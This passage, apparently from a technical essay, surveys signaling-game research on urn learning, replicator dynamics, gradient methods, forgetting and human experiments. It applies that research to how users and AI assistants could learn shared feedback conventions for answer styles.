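| 30, 30 and 40% | 69 | 31 | 0 | 85% |
| 25, 25 and 50% | 42 | 58 | 0 | 71% |
| 20, 20 and 60% | 12 | 80 | 8 | 52% |
| 10, 10 and 80% | 0 | 63 | 37 | 32% |

Suppose the user wants a brief answer 80 percent of the time and each of two other styles 10 percent of the time. In 63 of 100 runs, 90 percent of the answers fit the user's request. This rate can arise if the assistant never gives one of the two rarer styles, or if both share a button and each request for them succeeds half the time. In the other 37 runs, 80 percent of the answers fit, the same as if the assistant ignored the buttons and always gave a brief answer.

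The last column compares the average result with that of an assistant that ignores the buttons. At 10, 10 and 80 percent, ignoring the buttons gives a success rate of 80 percent, and perfect signaling would add 20 points. The average over Barrett's runs was 86.3 percent, so learning achieved only about a third of the possible gain. The overall success rate doesn't show this, because it was lower at 20, 20 and 60 percent, at about 81 percent, even though learning achieved more than half of the possible gain there.

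The common style makes the others harder to learn because it comes up first and most often. Suppose a brief answer has succeeded three times with each button before the user has asked for anything else. Each of the assistant's urns then contains four "brief" balls out of six. When the user first wants steps, the chance of getting them is one in six whichever button the user presses, down from one in three at the start. Requests for steps now succeed less often and so add fewer balls, while the common style keeps adding balls to every urn.

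The simulations can't show that urn learning never reaches full signaling at 10, 10 and 80 percent. If the true success rate were 3 percent, a set of 100 runs would still contain no successes about one time in twenty, and Barrett warns that a run that hasn't converged may still do so later. But the trend in this table is discouraging for the hope that people and machines will work out a code for rare preferences by trial and error, because preferences about real answers are seldom equally common.

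### Populations that learn

The urn results might seem to depend on the peculiar way that balls pile up. But much the same thing happens in large populations, where successful strategies spread and individuals need not learn at all. Theorists usually study such populations with the replicator dynamics:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,\bigl(\pi(s_i, x) - \pi(x, x)\bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses strategy $s_i$, and $\dot{x}_i$ is how fast that share changes. $\pi(s_i, x)$ is the strategy's average payoff against the current population, and $\pi(x,x)$ is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. In urn learning, each new ball has less effect as the urns fill up, and the process comes to follow a version of the replicator dynamics in which pairings of states and signals take the place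 of strategies.

Huttegger and colleagues summarize what theorists have proved about Lewis's game. With two equally likely states, almost every starting population ends in a signaling system. If one state is more likely than the other, a range of starting populations ends with receivers that always choose the act for the more likely state. With three or more states, there is always a range of starting populations that fails to reach a signaling system and typically ends in partial pooling.

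The group of colleagues who share the circle between brief answers and steps can illustrate why this range exists. Let $p$ be the share of requests for worked examples that go through the square rather than the triangle, and let $q$ be the share of circles that people answer briefly. Some newcomers now use the circle only for brief answers, the square for worked examples and the triangle for steps. When a newcomer meets one of the others, and each is equally likely to be the sender, they succeed with probability

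$$\frac{2 + p + q}{6}$$

The others succeed with each other two thirds of the time, and newcomers always succeed with each other. Working out the averages shows that newcomers do better than the rest only if their share of the population is above

$$\frac{2 - p - q}{6 - 2p - 2q}$$

If both balances are even ($p = q = \tfrac12$), the newcomers must make up a quarter of the group before their code starts to spread. If both balances are at 90 percent, about 8 percent of the group is enough. If nobody uses the triangle and everyone answers the circle briefly, then $p = q = 1$ and the threshold is zero.

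The partial pooling codes form a continuous region in which $p$ and $q$ can take any values from 0 to 1. A population that starts close enough to the region's interior has too few newcomers to change anything, and it moves back to partial pooling, perhaps with slightly different values of $p$ and $q$. One that starts close to the corner where the threshold is zero may escape to a signaling system, so the region is not technically an attractor. Mutation, which the equations leave out, can make escape easier.

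### Gradient learners

Most AI systems learn by gradient methods rather than by urns or the replicator dynamics. These methods estimate the direction in which a small change would raise the payoff, then take a step that way. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) studies them in a broad class of signaling games, including games with conflicting interests.

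Their main theorem is that an equilibrium in which the sender uses every signal is variationally stable exactly when it is strict. Variational stability means that, from any nearby pair of strategies, the players' combined incentives point back toward the equilibrium. Two standard families of learning algorithms are then certain to converge to it if they start close enough. In Lewis's game with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, this guarantee covers only the signaling systems.

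The theorem guarantees these incentives only in a small region, though the true region is probably larger. In the three-style game with equal probabilities, the guarantee covers only pairs of strategies that are already almost perfect. The probabilities of a wrong choice, added up over the user's three styles and the assistant's three buttons, must total less than about 4 percentage points. A rare preference can weaken the guarantee by lowering this limit. If the rarest style comes up only 10 percent of the time, the limit falls to about 1.3 points.

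Sahitaj and colleagues also ran four algorithms, including PPO, a policy-gradient method that developers have used to train language models. In a game with two states and two opposite codes, all four algorithms reached one of the codes in every run, and the starting point determined which one. In another game, where the players' interests conflict and the only equilibrium requires random choices, PPO and two of the others never settled. The fourth, which uses a prediction of the next gradient, settled every time.

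Gradient learners could still settle on partial pooling, even though it is not strict. The theorem shows that no single partial pooling code attracts all the strategies around it, but a learner could drift into the region of such codes and stop at whichever one it reaches. None of the experiments tests this, because none of the games with more than two states gives both players the same payoff.

The payoffs of the three-style game suggest that gradient learners could get stuck on a poor convention. In the code with the shared circle and even odds throughout, 66.7 percent of the answers fit. Suppose the user moves a tenth of the requests for steps to the triangle, and the assistant starts to answer the triangle with steps a tenth of the time. Both changes are toward a signaling system, but the success rate falls from 50 to 46 percent for requests for steps and from 100 to 95 percent for requests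 for worked examples, which lowers the overall rate to 63.7 percent. A learner that follows the slope of the payoff would undo the changes. Real training estimates the slope from samples, and whether the noise in those estimates would be enough to free the learner is an empirical question.

### Channels that nobody uses

Gradient learners may also fail to communicate at all. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, argues that a training run that ends with the agents ignoring their communication channel has reached a babbling equilibrium rather than malfunctioned. In a babbling equilibrium, the sender's messages are unrelated to what it knows, and the receiver disregards them. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium, and neither a larger channel nor a better optimizer removes it.

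The argument is theoretical, and it seems to conflict with the result of Argiento and colleagues, whose learners always escape from babbling in the simplest game. Both can be right, because the escape can be very slow. By the formula $\tfrac12 + 2ab$, if the user and the assistant each lean toward the same code by one percentage point, they succeed 50.02 percent of the time. That advantage over babbling is so slight that a learner would need a great many rounds to detect it among random successes and failures. Argiento and colleagues' theorem allows for infinitely many rounds, while a training run has a limited number. If one state is more common than the other, ignoring the signals can be stable even with unlimited rounds, as it is in the replicator dynamics.

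A rising payoff alone doesn't show that agents communicate, because they may be coordinating in some other way. Garrido-Merchán describes how researchers instead check whether the sender's messages depend on what it knows and whether the receiver's actions depend on the messages. These checks detect babbling, but the code with the shared circle would pass both, because the user's choice of button depends on the style they want and the assistant's answer depends on the button. To find the shared circle, a designer would have to measure success separately for each style, which requires a way to know what users wanted other than the button they pressed.

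## Learning rules that avoid poor conventions, and how people learn

Urn learners get stuck in poor conventions because a failed answer changes nothing and old rewards never lose their weight. Other learning rules change one or both of these features, and some reach a signaling system every time. But they tend to be slower, leave lasting errors or make good codes fragile.

### Punishing failure

Barrett let players remove a ball after each failure, as long as at least one of each kind stayed in the urn. If a success adds $r$ balls and a failure removes $m$, a choice that succeeds with probability $s$ gains on average

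$$r\,s - m\,(1-s)$$

balls each time a player makes it. This is positive only if $s$ is above $m/(r+m)$. Without punishment, any success at all is enough for a choice to grow. If reward and punishment are equal, the choice has to succeed more than half the time.

In the code with the shared circle, one of the two styles nearly always succeeds less than half the time. If the assistant answers the circle briefly 60 percent of the time, requests for steps succeed only 40 percent of the time. With equal reward and punishment, the user then loses circle balls from the "steps" urn until they start trying other buttons. If each success adds two balls and each failure removes one, the user loses circle balls only when the less frequent style succeeds less than a third of the time, so more of the poor codes survive.

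Barrett ran each version 1,000 times for a million rounds.

| Balls added after success, removed after failure | Success rate a choice needs in order to grow | Four-state runs above 80% success | Eight-state runs above 87.5% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | above 0% | 78.1% | 40.6% |
| 4, 1 | above 20% | 89.1% | not tested |
| 3, 1 | above 25% | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| 2, 1 | above 33% | 96.0% | 88.8% |
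| 1, 1 | above 50% | 99.2% | 18.5% |
| 1, 2 | above 67% | 76.0% | not tested |

Equal punishment nearly eliminates failure with four states but does great harm with eight, where almost a fifth of the runs ended with a success rate below 50 percent. The harm starts early in learning. After a first success with eight styles, two of the nine balls in the assistant's urn are right, so the next time the user presses that button for the same style, there is a 78 percent chance that the assistant answers wrong and the user loses the ball just gained. With four styles, the chance is 60 percent. The best punishment therefore depends on how many preferences there are, which a designer may not know.

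Players could instead adjust the punishment as they go. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) studies a rule that psychologists developed to describe human learning, in which people judge each payoff against what they have come to expect. It cites a 1928 experiment in which monkeys used to getting bananas did worse at a task when they were rewarded with lettuce. If the expected payoff is $\rho$, a success counts as $1-\rho$ and a failure as $-\rho$.

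In Barrett and Zollman's version, expectations fall twice as fast after a failure as they rise after a success. For a pair that succeeds one time in eight, $\rho$ settles near 0.07, so failures have little effect. For a pair stuck at a two-thirds success rate, it settles near 0.5, which makes punishment equal to reward. Players therefore receive little punishment for failure while they are still looking for a code, and much more once they have settled for a poor one.

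Simulations give different results for how well this works. Barrett found success rates above 99 percent in all 617 runs of a three-state game, each ten million rounds long, with settings fitted to human data. With similar settings but a million rounds and a different weighting of failures, Barrett and Zollman found an average of 82 percent, and 3.5 percent of runs ended below 80 percent. The average rose to 99.5 percent when players updated only the choice they had made, but three runs in a thousand still failed.

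### Forgetting

Punishment erases some of the players' past successes. Players can also gradually forget all their experience, whether or not the last answer was right. Barrett and Zollman tested this in a case where ordinary urn learning does poorly, with three states that occur 80, 10 and 10 percent of the time. When players discounted an urn's contents by 0.1 percent each time they used it, 36 percent of the runs ended below 93 percent success. When they discounted by 1 percent, no runs did, and the average success rate was 98.6 percent. That average is 93 percent of the possible gain over ignoring the buttons, compared with about a third for urn learners who forget nothing.

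More forgetting lowered the average, to 96.4 percent with a discount of 10 percent and 93.7 percent with 30 percent, because the players were losing the experience that supported their good code. Even at 1 percent, no run did better than 98.7 percent, since these players never become quite sure of any convention, which is also how they escape poor ones.

Barrett also tried randomly changing the players' memories. After every round, the program multiplied the number of balls of each kind in every urn by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. With three, four and eight states, all 100 runs of a million rounds approached perfect signaling. These random changes are also a kind of forgetting. The factors average 1, but a number that rises by 20 percent and then falls by 20 percent ends up 4 percent lower. Without new rewards, a typical number halves about every hundred rounds.

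The noise has to grow with the accumulated weight. Multiplying an urn's 200,000 balls by 0.8 removes 40,000, while one accidental success adds only one. Barrett found that noise in the sender's signals alone did not help. Factors closer to 1 took longer to work. With factors between 0.8 and 1.2, a third of four-state runs were still below 80 percent success after 100,000 rounds, but none were after 200,000. With factors between 0.95 and 1.05, 17 of 100 runs were still below 80 percent after 300,000 rounds, and a separate set of 100 runs had no failures after ten million.

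Fixing the size of the urns also keeps experience from piling up. In what Barrett calls Moran learning, each urn always holds 3,000 balls, and each added ball replaces another. With this rule alone, 20 of 700 three-state runs ended below 80 percent success. Occasionally swapping a ball at random eliminated nearly all the failures but caused lasting errors. The success rate was about 85 percent with swaps in one round in ten, 92 percent with one in twenty and 98 percent with one in a hundred. At the lowest rate, three of 800 runs were still below 80 percent after ten million rounds, apparently because they were slow rather than stuck. When Barrett allowed the last ball of a kind to disappear and left out the random swaps, some pairs got stuck permanently, for instance because the assistant no longer had a ball for one of the styles in any urn.

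The most forgetful rule that Barrett and Zollman study is win-stay/lose-randomize. Each player remembers one choice for each style or button, repeats it after a success and picks again at random after a failure. They prove that this always leads to a signaling system in the end, for any equal number of states, signals and acts and however rare some of the states are. A signaling system is the only pair of habits that never fails, so it is the only place where the players can stop. From anywhere else, some sequence of failures and lucky choices leads there. Because there are finitely many pairs of habits, some number of rounds $n$ is enough to get there with at least some small probability $e$, whatever the starting point. After $k$ stretches of $n$ rounds, the probability that the players are still searching is at most

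$$(1-e)^k$$

which approaches zero.

A pair can repair a poor code after only two failures. Suppose the user presses the circle for both brief answers and steps, and the assistant always reads it as "brief". When the user wants steps, the answer is wrong. With probability 1/9, the user then switches to the triangle for steps while the assistant keeps its reading of the circle. At the next request for steps, the triangle brings a worked example, which is also wrong. With probability 1/9, the user stays with the triangle while the assistant starts reading it as "steps". The probability of both changes is 1/81. Barrett's stuck urn players would have needed billions of requests to add one ball in the right place.

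This readiness to change can also disrupt good codes. If the user's finger slips once, both players may change their habits, which causes more failures and more changes. Some of Barrett and Zollman's other players avoid this by averaging recent payoffs and favoring whichever choice has the best average. When they favored it only weakly, no run came close to perfect signaling within 10,000 rounds, however much the players forgot, but with the strongest preference tested, between 96 and 100 percent of runs did.

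### Experiments and mutations

Another rule is probe and adjust, which Skyrms (2014) analyzes in *Learning to Signal with Two Kinds of Trial and Error*. A player usually repeats what they did last time for the same style or button. Occasionally they try something else at random and compare the payoff with the previous one. They keep the new choice if it did better, go back if it did worse, and flip a coin if the payoffs were equal.

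The coin flips let players leave a shared button. If the user's last request for steps failed with the circle and an experiment with the triangle fails too, the user may keep the triangle anyway. When the assistant later experiments with steps in response to the triangle, the answer fits, and the assistant keeps that reading. Skyrms shows that, with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, probe and adjust leads to a signaling system with probability one. The argument is of the same kind as for win-stay/lose-randomize, and it assumes that the two players never experiment at the same time. In *Learning to Signal with Probe and Adjust*, Skyrms (2013) corrected an earlier version of the proof, noting that players' current habits do not always determine what they last earned, but the conclusion stands.

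A single mistake does not make these players abandon a good code, but every time they experiment with a change to it, they get a wrong answer. The rule also works poorly when payoffs are random. In Skyrms's example, one slot machine pays out 90 percent of the time and another 50 percent. A probe-and-adjust player ends up using the better machine only 70 percent of the time, while an urn learner eventually uses it almost always. An assistant that understands the user's button but sometimes writes a poor answer would make payoffs random in the same way.

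In a large population, mutation plays the part of experiments. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2015), in *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games*, add it to the replicator dynamics for three equally likely states. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of requests for style $i$ that go through button $j$, $q_{ji}$ the share of presses of that button that bring style $i$, and $a_i$ the average success of requests for style $i$. Then

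$$\dot{p}_{ij} = p_{ij}\,(q_{ji} - a_i) + \varepsilon\,(1 - 3p_{ij})$$

The first term is selection, and the second is mutation at a small rate $\varepsilon$, which pulls every share toward one third. A similar equation describes the receivers.

In the code with the shared circle, mutation makes equal use of the square and the triangle unstable. If people use the triangle a little less than the square, selection corrects misreadings of it less often, so it becomes the less reliable button and people use it even less. The population moves toward the point where the triangle is almost free for another meaning, and a better code can then spread.

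Hofbauer and Huttegger found only unstable resting points near pooling codes and only stable ones near signaling systems. A numerical search found no other resting points, but they could not prove that none exist. Their analysis also does not cover states with unequal probabilities, which are the harder case for communication.

Mutation also causes lasting errors. Near a signaling system, each wrong button gets a share of the requests equal to the mutation rate, $\varepsilon$. If the rate is 1 percent for both senders and receivers, senders press the right button and receivers read it correctly 98 percent of the time each, so about 96 percent of the answers fit. Lower rates mean fewer errors but a slower escape. Based on the leading terms of Hofbauer and Huttegger's stability calculation, a small imbalance grows at a rate of about $2\varepsilon$, so cutting mutation to a tenth makes the start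 of the escape about ten times slower.

### Considering one button at a time

In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (2025), Shearer gives the user an urn for each button, containing balls for the styles. In ordinary urn learning, the user has an urn for each style, and nothing prevents two of these urns from filling up with balls for the circle. Under Shearer's rule, a user who wants steps draws a ball from the circle's urn and presses the circle if the ball is labeled "steps". Otherwise, the user tries the square's urn and then the triangle's, and does nothing if no draw matches. The assistant has an urn for each style, containing balls for the buttons, and considers the styles one by one in the same way. Both players add a ball after a success.

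Let $x_{ij}$ be the proportion of balls for style $i$ in the urn for button $j$. The probability that the user presses button $j$ for that style is

$$x_{ij}\prod_{k<j}(1-x_{ik})$$

The product is the probability that the user has passed over all the earlier buttons. If the circle's urn fills up with "brief" balls, "steps" balls make up only a small share of it, so a user who wants steps usually moves on to the next button. Psychologists call this kind of effect lateral inhibition. Other models have to add it by punishing failures or removing the balls of competing choices, but here it follows from how the urns are arranged.

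The drawback is that the players succeed less often at first. With three styles and one ball of each kind in every urn, the user presses no button 8 times in 27, and the assistant may also fail to answer. As a result, 16.5 percent of first requests succeed, half the rate in ordinary urn learning.

In the long run, the rule performs well even for rare preferences. Shearer simulated five states with probabilities ranging from 1.3 to 32 percent. After ten million rounds, 99.1 percent of 10,000 runs had a success probability above 99.9 percent, and success was almost as high in the rare states as in the common ones.

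Shearer states that the rule converges to a signaling system with probability one for any equal number of states and signals, whatever the states' probabilities and whatever positive numbers of balls the urns start with. The proof in the appendix assumes that each urn's proportions settle at 0 or 1 and shows that the code is then a signaling system, so it doesn't rule out players who never settle or who keep mixing their choices. Shearer writes out the last step only for two states and says that the same argument, with many more terms, covers the general case. The simulations suggest that the full claim is true.

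The model also requires that both players consider their options in a fixed order and be free to do nothing. Shearer acknowledges that doing nothing is not strictly a move in Lewis's game. An assistant could come close to doing nothing by asking the user to press again instead of guessing.

### What people do in the laboratory

People learn to signal much faster than urn learners do. In *How signaling conventions are established*, Cochran and Barrett (2020) ran 16 sessions, each with six senders and six receivers. A computer randomly paired senders with receivers in every round, and games usually lasted 60 rounds. States and signals were unfamiliar symbols, chosen so that no signal would seem a natural match for any state. After each round, both partners saw the state, the signal, the act and whether they had succeeded, and success increased what they could earn.

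| States | Signals | Sessions | Sessions that reached or approached the best possible convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 3 |

Eight sessions per game are too few to show whether spare signals make success less likely. The poor result in the last row is clearer. Even the best convention in that game succeeds only two thirds of the time, and four of the groups had 90 rounds to find a convention. Groups seldom reached 100 percent in any game because a few people forgot, experimented or refused to change. In one two-state session, several senders stuck to conflicting codes, and the success rate over 60 rounds was 53 percent.

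Cochran and Barrett compare their results with two earlier experiments. In 1998 Andreas Blume and colleagues found that small groups of senders and receivers formed conventions fairly quickly in a two-state game, but their participants could see everyone's past choices. Bruner and colleagues, in *David Lewis in the Lab*, gave participants no such history. With three states and three signals, some but not all of their groups reached a signaling system.

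The participants were not learning as urn players do, because they repeated their first successful choices too often. An urn player with two options and one ball for each would repeat a first successful choice two thirds of the time. In the game with two states and two signals, 90 percent of senders and 92 percent of receivers repeated it. But after a few failures in a row, people also gave up choices that had a long record of success. Cochran and Barrett therefore propose win-stay/lose-shift with inertia, where a player repeats what works and switches only after a certain number of consecutive failures. In the successful sessions of the game with two states and two signals, simulated players who switched after two failures matched the average success rates more than eight times as closely as urn learners did.

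That comparison uses the simplest urn rule, and Cochran and Barrett note that versions with larger rewards and some punishment or forgetting might fit better. The proposed rule also does not describe every participant. Some never changed their first choices, while others, when they switched, chose signals they were not already using for something else.

Another paper by Cochran and Barrett, *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021), proves that two players with this rule reach a signaling system with probability one in any game with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, unless there are only two states and both players switch after every failure. In that case, they can keep switching at the same time and never coordinate. This doesn't happen if either player waits for more than one failure before switching.

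Patience also preserves the parts of a code that already work. Suppose the user presses the circle for both brief answers and steps, and the assistant reads it as "brief", so every request for steps fails. If the assistant switched after one failure, it would lose its correct reading for brief answers. If it waits for several failures in a row, any request for a brief answer resets its count for the circle, while the user's count for steps keeps rising. The user then switches signals for steps, which is the change needed to tell the two requests apart. In simulations with equally patient players, learning was fastest when they waited for about three failures with two states, six with five states and eight with ten. Learning could still be slow. With ten states, even the fastest pairs had only just passed 90 percent after 6,000 rounds.

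When there are more states than signals, players with this rule never settle on a code, because every code fails for some requests. Urn learners do settle, and in the game with three states and two signals they reach the highest possible success rate, two thirds. Human participants had trouble with this game, which is part of Cochran and Barrett's evidence for their rule. This is also discouraging for feedback, since people usually have more preferences than a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down can distinguish.

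The experiments do not show whether people get stuck on partial pooling. Partial pooling cannot occur with two states, and Cochran and Barrett did not test a game with three states and three signals. Bruner and colleagues' mixed results might reflect pooling or only a lack of time.

### When one side is a trained model

The proofs for the human-like rule assume that both players see when they fail and that both eventually change. In the laboratory, receivers also learned after each round what the right act would have been, whereas an assistant may not even detect that it failed.

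An assistant may also learn nothing lasting from a user's reactions, because the company has fixed the model's parameters and the model has no other form of memory. Any lasting adjustment then has to come from the user.

How well this works depends on the assistant's existing code. If each button reliably brings a different style, a user who starts with random guesses and switches after each failure will find the right buttons after about four wrong answers on average. If no button brings steps, the user will keep switching without success whenever they want steps, and at most two thirds of the answers will fit. No learning rule for the user can raise that limit. Randomness in the assistant's answers is unlikely to fix the code either. The assistant might occasionally answer the triangle with steps, but unless it learns from that success, it will be no more likely to do so again.

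Retraining gives the assistant a chance to change, but much more slowly than people do. People in the experiments often switched after a few failures, while a company might retrain its model after months, on data from many users. By then, a user who tried the triangle for steps has probably given it up. In Cochran and Barrett's simulations, a moderate difference in patience between sender and receiver sped up learning, but the differences they tested were as small as five failures against seven.

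An assistant that can refer back to the conversation or keep notes about the user could adjust sooner. It might record that the triangle failed twice when the user wanted steps, and try a different reading next time. This memory would be closer to what the successful rules require than another million rounds of accumulated reward, if the user can tell the assistant when an answer is wrong.

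## Whether spare or combined signals solve the problem

A designer can also change the signals instead of the learning rule. Extra buttons, sequences of presses and finer rating scales allow a code to distinguish more preferences, but the user and the assistant still have to learn the code.

### Too few signals

If the user has only a circle and a square to signal the three styles, at most two thirds of the answers can match the style the user wants. Urn learners reliably approach this limit. In Barrett's simulations, all 200 runs with three states and two signals approached a success rate of two thirds, and all 200 with four states and two signals approached one half. With four states and three signals, 199 runs approached the maximum of three quarters and one approached one half.

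Learners make the best use of their signals more often when they have too few than when they have exactly enough. A code wastes signals if one style has several to itself while other styles share one. This can't happen with two buttons and three styles, because if one style had both buttons, none would be left for the others. Under the conditions Hu and colleagues found for the outcome of urn learning, one style must have its own button while the other two share the second. With four styles and three buttons, waste is possible because one style can have two buttons while the other three share the third. That code succeeds half the time, as Barrett's one exceptional run did.

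Two kinds of code succeed two thirds of the time in the game with three styles and two buttons. In the first, the user presses the circle for brief answers and the square for both other styles, and the assistant answers the square sometimes with steps and sometimes with a worked example, so every style is available some of the time. In the second, the assistant always reads the circle as "brief" and the square as "steps", so a user who wants a worked example may press either button and never gets one. Skyrms reports that simulated learners always ended up with the first kind. It also conveys more information, 0.92 bits compared with 0.67 for the second kind if the user presses the two buttons equally often for worked examples.

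The number of signals needed depends on what the assistant can do. Skyrms describes a game with three states but only two acts. One act is right in the first state and the other in the third, while in the middle state the two acts earn $1-e$ and $e$. Two signals are enough because a third could not lead to a different act. Learners found the best code for every value of $e$, grouping the middle state with the neighbor whose act earned more there. Even at $e = 0.5$, where the best payoff in the middle state is lowest, the average payoff is 0.83. (Skyrms's draft gives 2/3, but the three payoffs are 1, 0.5 and 1.) An assistant that can write in only two styles would likewise gain nothing from a third button.

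### Spare signals

Failures are much rarer when the user has more buttons than styles. The table shows the results of Barrett's simulations, which ran each game 200 times for a million rounds per run. It also gives the number of codes that satisfy Hu and colleagues' conditions, counting two codes as different if they connect states to signals differently.

| States | Signals | Possible codes | Codes in which states share a signal | Runs short of full signaling |
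|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 9 (60%) | 12% |
| 3 | 4 | 48 | 12 (25%) | 1.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 165 | 15 (9%) | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 184 | 160 (87%) | 18.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 680 | 440 (65%) | 3% |
| 4 | 6 | 2,664 | 1,104 (41%) | 1.5% |

The first spare signal clearly helps. The evidence for the second is weaker, because 1.5 percent is only three runs out of 200.

Barrett explains that the extra signals fill gaps in the code. Suppose brief answers and steps both come to rely on the circle. With three buttons, the code stays that way only if worked examples take over both the square and the triangle. With five buttons, worked examples have to take over four. If even one of the four becomes attached to brief answers or to steps, the two styles no longer depend on the same button. The number of possible codes with a shared signal still rises as buttons are added, but the number of signaling systems rises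 much faster. (The counts are not probabilities, since learners reach some codes more often than others.)

Spare signals never rule out pooling, however. Here is a code with three styles and five buttons:

| The user wants | The user presses |
|---|---|
| a brief answer | circle |
| step by step | circle |
| a worked example | square, triangle, star or cross |

The two styles in the first component share one button, and the one style in the second has four. Every style and button has a connection. The code therefore meets both of Hu and colleagues' conditions, and urn learning has a positive probability of ending in it. Two thirds of the answers fit, and the buttons convey 0.92 bits, the same as with two or three buttons. This could still happen with a hundred buttons, because worked examples could take 99 of them and leave the other two styles to share one.

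With only two styles, spare buttons don't cause this harm, because if both styles shared one button, no style would be left for the other buttons to signal. Skyrms found that learners with two states and three signals always signaled efficiently, and learned about as fast as those with two signals.

Barrett tested spare signals only with equally common states, so these runs don't show whether a spare button would help a user who wants worked examples 10 percent of the time, the case where ordinary urn learning does worst.

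### The cost of synonyms

Spare signals usually survive as synonyms, because neither side has a reason to drop a button that works. Suppose a pair with five buttons settles on two for brief answers, two for steps and one for worked examples. If the user wants each style equally often and alternates evenly between synonyms, the presses have an entropy of 2.25 bits, of which 1.58 bits are about the style and 0.67 bits come from the choice between synonyms. A designer who judged by the variety of presses would overestimate how much they conveyed.

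Synonyms also take time to learn, since an urn-learning assistant has to learn each button separately. If a user spread their requests evenly over twenty buttons, the assistant would see each button in about one round in twenty.

### Inventing new signals

Instead of choosing the number of signals beforehand, a designer could let the sender add them as needed. Alexander, Skyrms and Zabell (2012), in *Inventing new signals*, extended urn learning in this way. Ventura, in *Signaling in an Unknown World*, describes the rule step by step:

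1. Each of the sender's urns starts with a single black ball.
2. If the sender draws a colored ball, they send the signal it stands for, and both players learn as usual.
3. If the sender draws the black ball, they send a completely new signal, and the receiver picks an act at random.
4. If the act fits, the sender adds a ball for the new signal and the receiver starts an urn for it. If not, they discard the signal. The black ball goes back either way.

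The urn always holds one black ball, so once it has gained $n$ other balls, it produces a new signal with probability $1/(n+1)$. The sender therefore invents signals often at first and less often later. If nearly every signal succeeds, the sender draws the black ball fewer than five times on average between an urn's thousandth success and its hundred-thousandth.

Alexander and colleagues found that invention helps players avoid both total and partial pooling. The stuck pair in Barrett's simulations can illustrate why. They would need about 4.5 billion requests for steps to succeed once with the square or the triangle. If the user's full "steps" urn also held a black ball, it would produce a new signal about once in 127,000 requests. The assistant has no habits for a new signal, so it would guess right a third of the time, and the first success would take about 380,000 requests.

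Once the new signal has succeeded, it can only become more common, because it soon works every time, while the circle works less than half the time as a request for steps. But it grows slowly when it competes with more than a hundred thousand circle balls. A rough calculation suggests that the new signal would need over a hundred million rounds to account for a tenth of the requests for steps. Invention probably helps most early on, before a poor code has been heavily reinforced. The same should be true of a button that a company adds to an existing interface, if the assistant keeps everything it learned before.

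Players who invent signals also end up with more than they need. Skyrms ran simulations in which the sender started with no signals and had to invent them. *On Evolution of Compositionality* (Brinkhorst, 2014) reports that a signaling system developed, and that players had between 5 and 25 signals after 100,000 rounds. Most players mainly used a smaller set, but even that set could include synonyms.

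Forgetting can remove surplus signals, depending on what the sender forgets. Alexander and colleagues compared two rules, both of which start by picking one of the sender's urns at random. The first removes a ball at random. The second picks a type of ball at random and removes one ball of that type. If an urn contains 990 circles and 10 squares, the first rule removes a square only once in a hundred times, so squares tend to remain. The second removes a square half the time, so the squares are gone after about twenty removals unless reinforcement adds more. Ventura notes that the second rule made signaling more efficient, while the first left many signals unused. *Learning to signal in a dynamic world* (Alexander, 2014) reports that simple reinforcement learning often leads to efficient codes, though not necessarily ones with the fewest possible signals, while reinforcement with forgetting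 frequently leads to codes that are both efficient and minimal.

That paper also considers a world in which the states and their correct acts change over time. Neither kind of learner learned to signal there. Learners that discounted the past did, but the meanings of their signals drifted. Ventura's players faced a milder version, in which they discovered new states at a decreasing rate. They learned to communicate as long as they kept invention and forgetting in balance. Their rare signals changed more than their common ones because chance affects rare signals more. If feedback works similarly, the signals for unusual preferences would be the least stable part of a code.

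A user can't add a button to a fixed rating form, but they might still invent a signal, for instance by giving one star and then changing it to three. The assistant can learn what this means only if its designers recorded the change differently from an ordinary three-star rating.

### Combining signals

Two signals in a row can distinguish four styles even if each has only two possible values. Suppose the user wants answers that are either brief or long and either plain or technical. One press can indicate length and the next tone:

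| | Second press: circle | Second press: square |
|---|---|---|
| First press: circle | brief and plain | brief and technical |
| First press: square | long and plain | long and technical |

Barrett modeled combined signals with two senders. Both see the state, and each sends one of two signals without knowing what the other sent. The receiver sees both signals and who sent each one. *The Evolution of Coding in Signaling Games* (Barrett, 2009) calls such extensions of Lewis's game syntactic games. Brinkhorst points out that a single sender could play both parts by signaling twice.

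The two senders have to learn to convey different information. If both use the circle for brief answers and the square for long ones, the second signal repeats the first and only half of the answers fit. Barrett's senders usually avoided this, but they fell short of full signaling somewhat more often than a single sender with four signals did.

| Rounds per run | Failures with two senders, two signals each | Failures with one sender, four signals |
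|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 26.9% | 21.9% |
| 10 million | 25% | 17% |
| 100 million | 27% | 19% |

The first row covers 2,000 runs with two senders and 1,000 with one, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of five percentage points. In both games, the failed runs approached a success rate of three quarters. Combining signals therefore gives learners enough messages for all four states but doesn't prevent them from merging two of those states.

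With eight states, three senders with two signals each reached full signaling in 33 percent of runs, compared with 41 percent for one sender with eight signals. When each success added three balls and each failure removed one, the three senders reached full signaling in 84 percent of runs and the single sender in 77 percent. The better arrangement seems to depend on the learning rule, which affected the results much more than the arrangement did.

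Brinkhorst let messages vary in length. The sender starts with messages of one symbol, or none, and sometimes draws a "magic ball" that lets it add another symbol to a particular message. The receiver starts by ignoring the message. When it draws a magic ball, it begins using the next symbol and copies what it has learned so far into the urns for the longer messages. If a circle used to lead to either a brief answer or steps, a circle followed by a circle and a circle followed by a square both start with that meaning, and further rewards can then give them different meanings.

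| Eight states, one million rounds | Runs with success of at least 87.5% |
|---|---|
| Barrett's three senders, two signals each | 33% |
| One sender, one of eight signals | 41% |
| Variable length, two symbols | 54% |
| Variable length, eight symbols | 99% |

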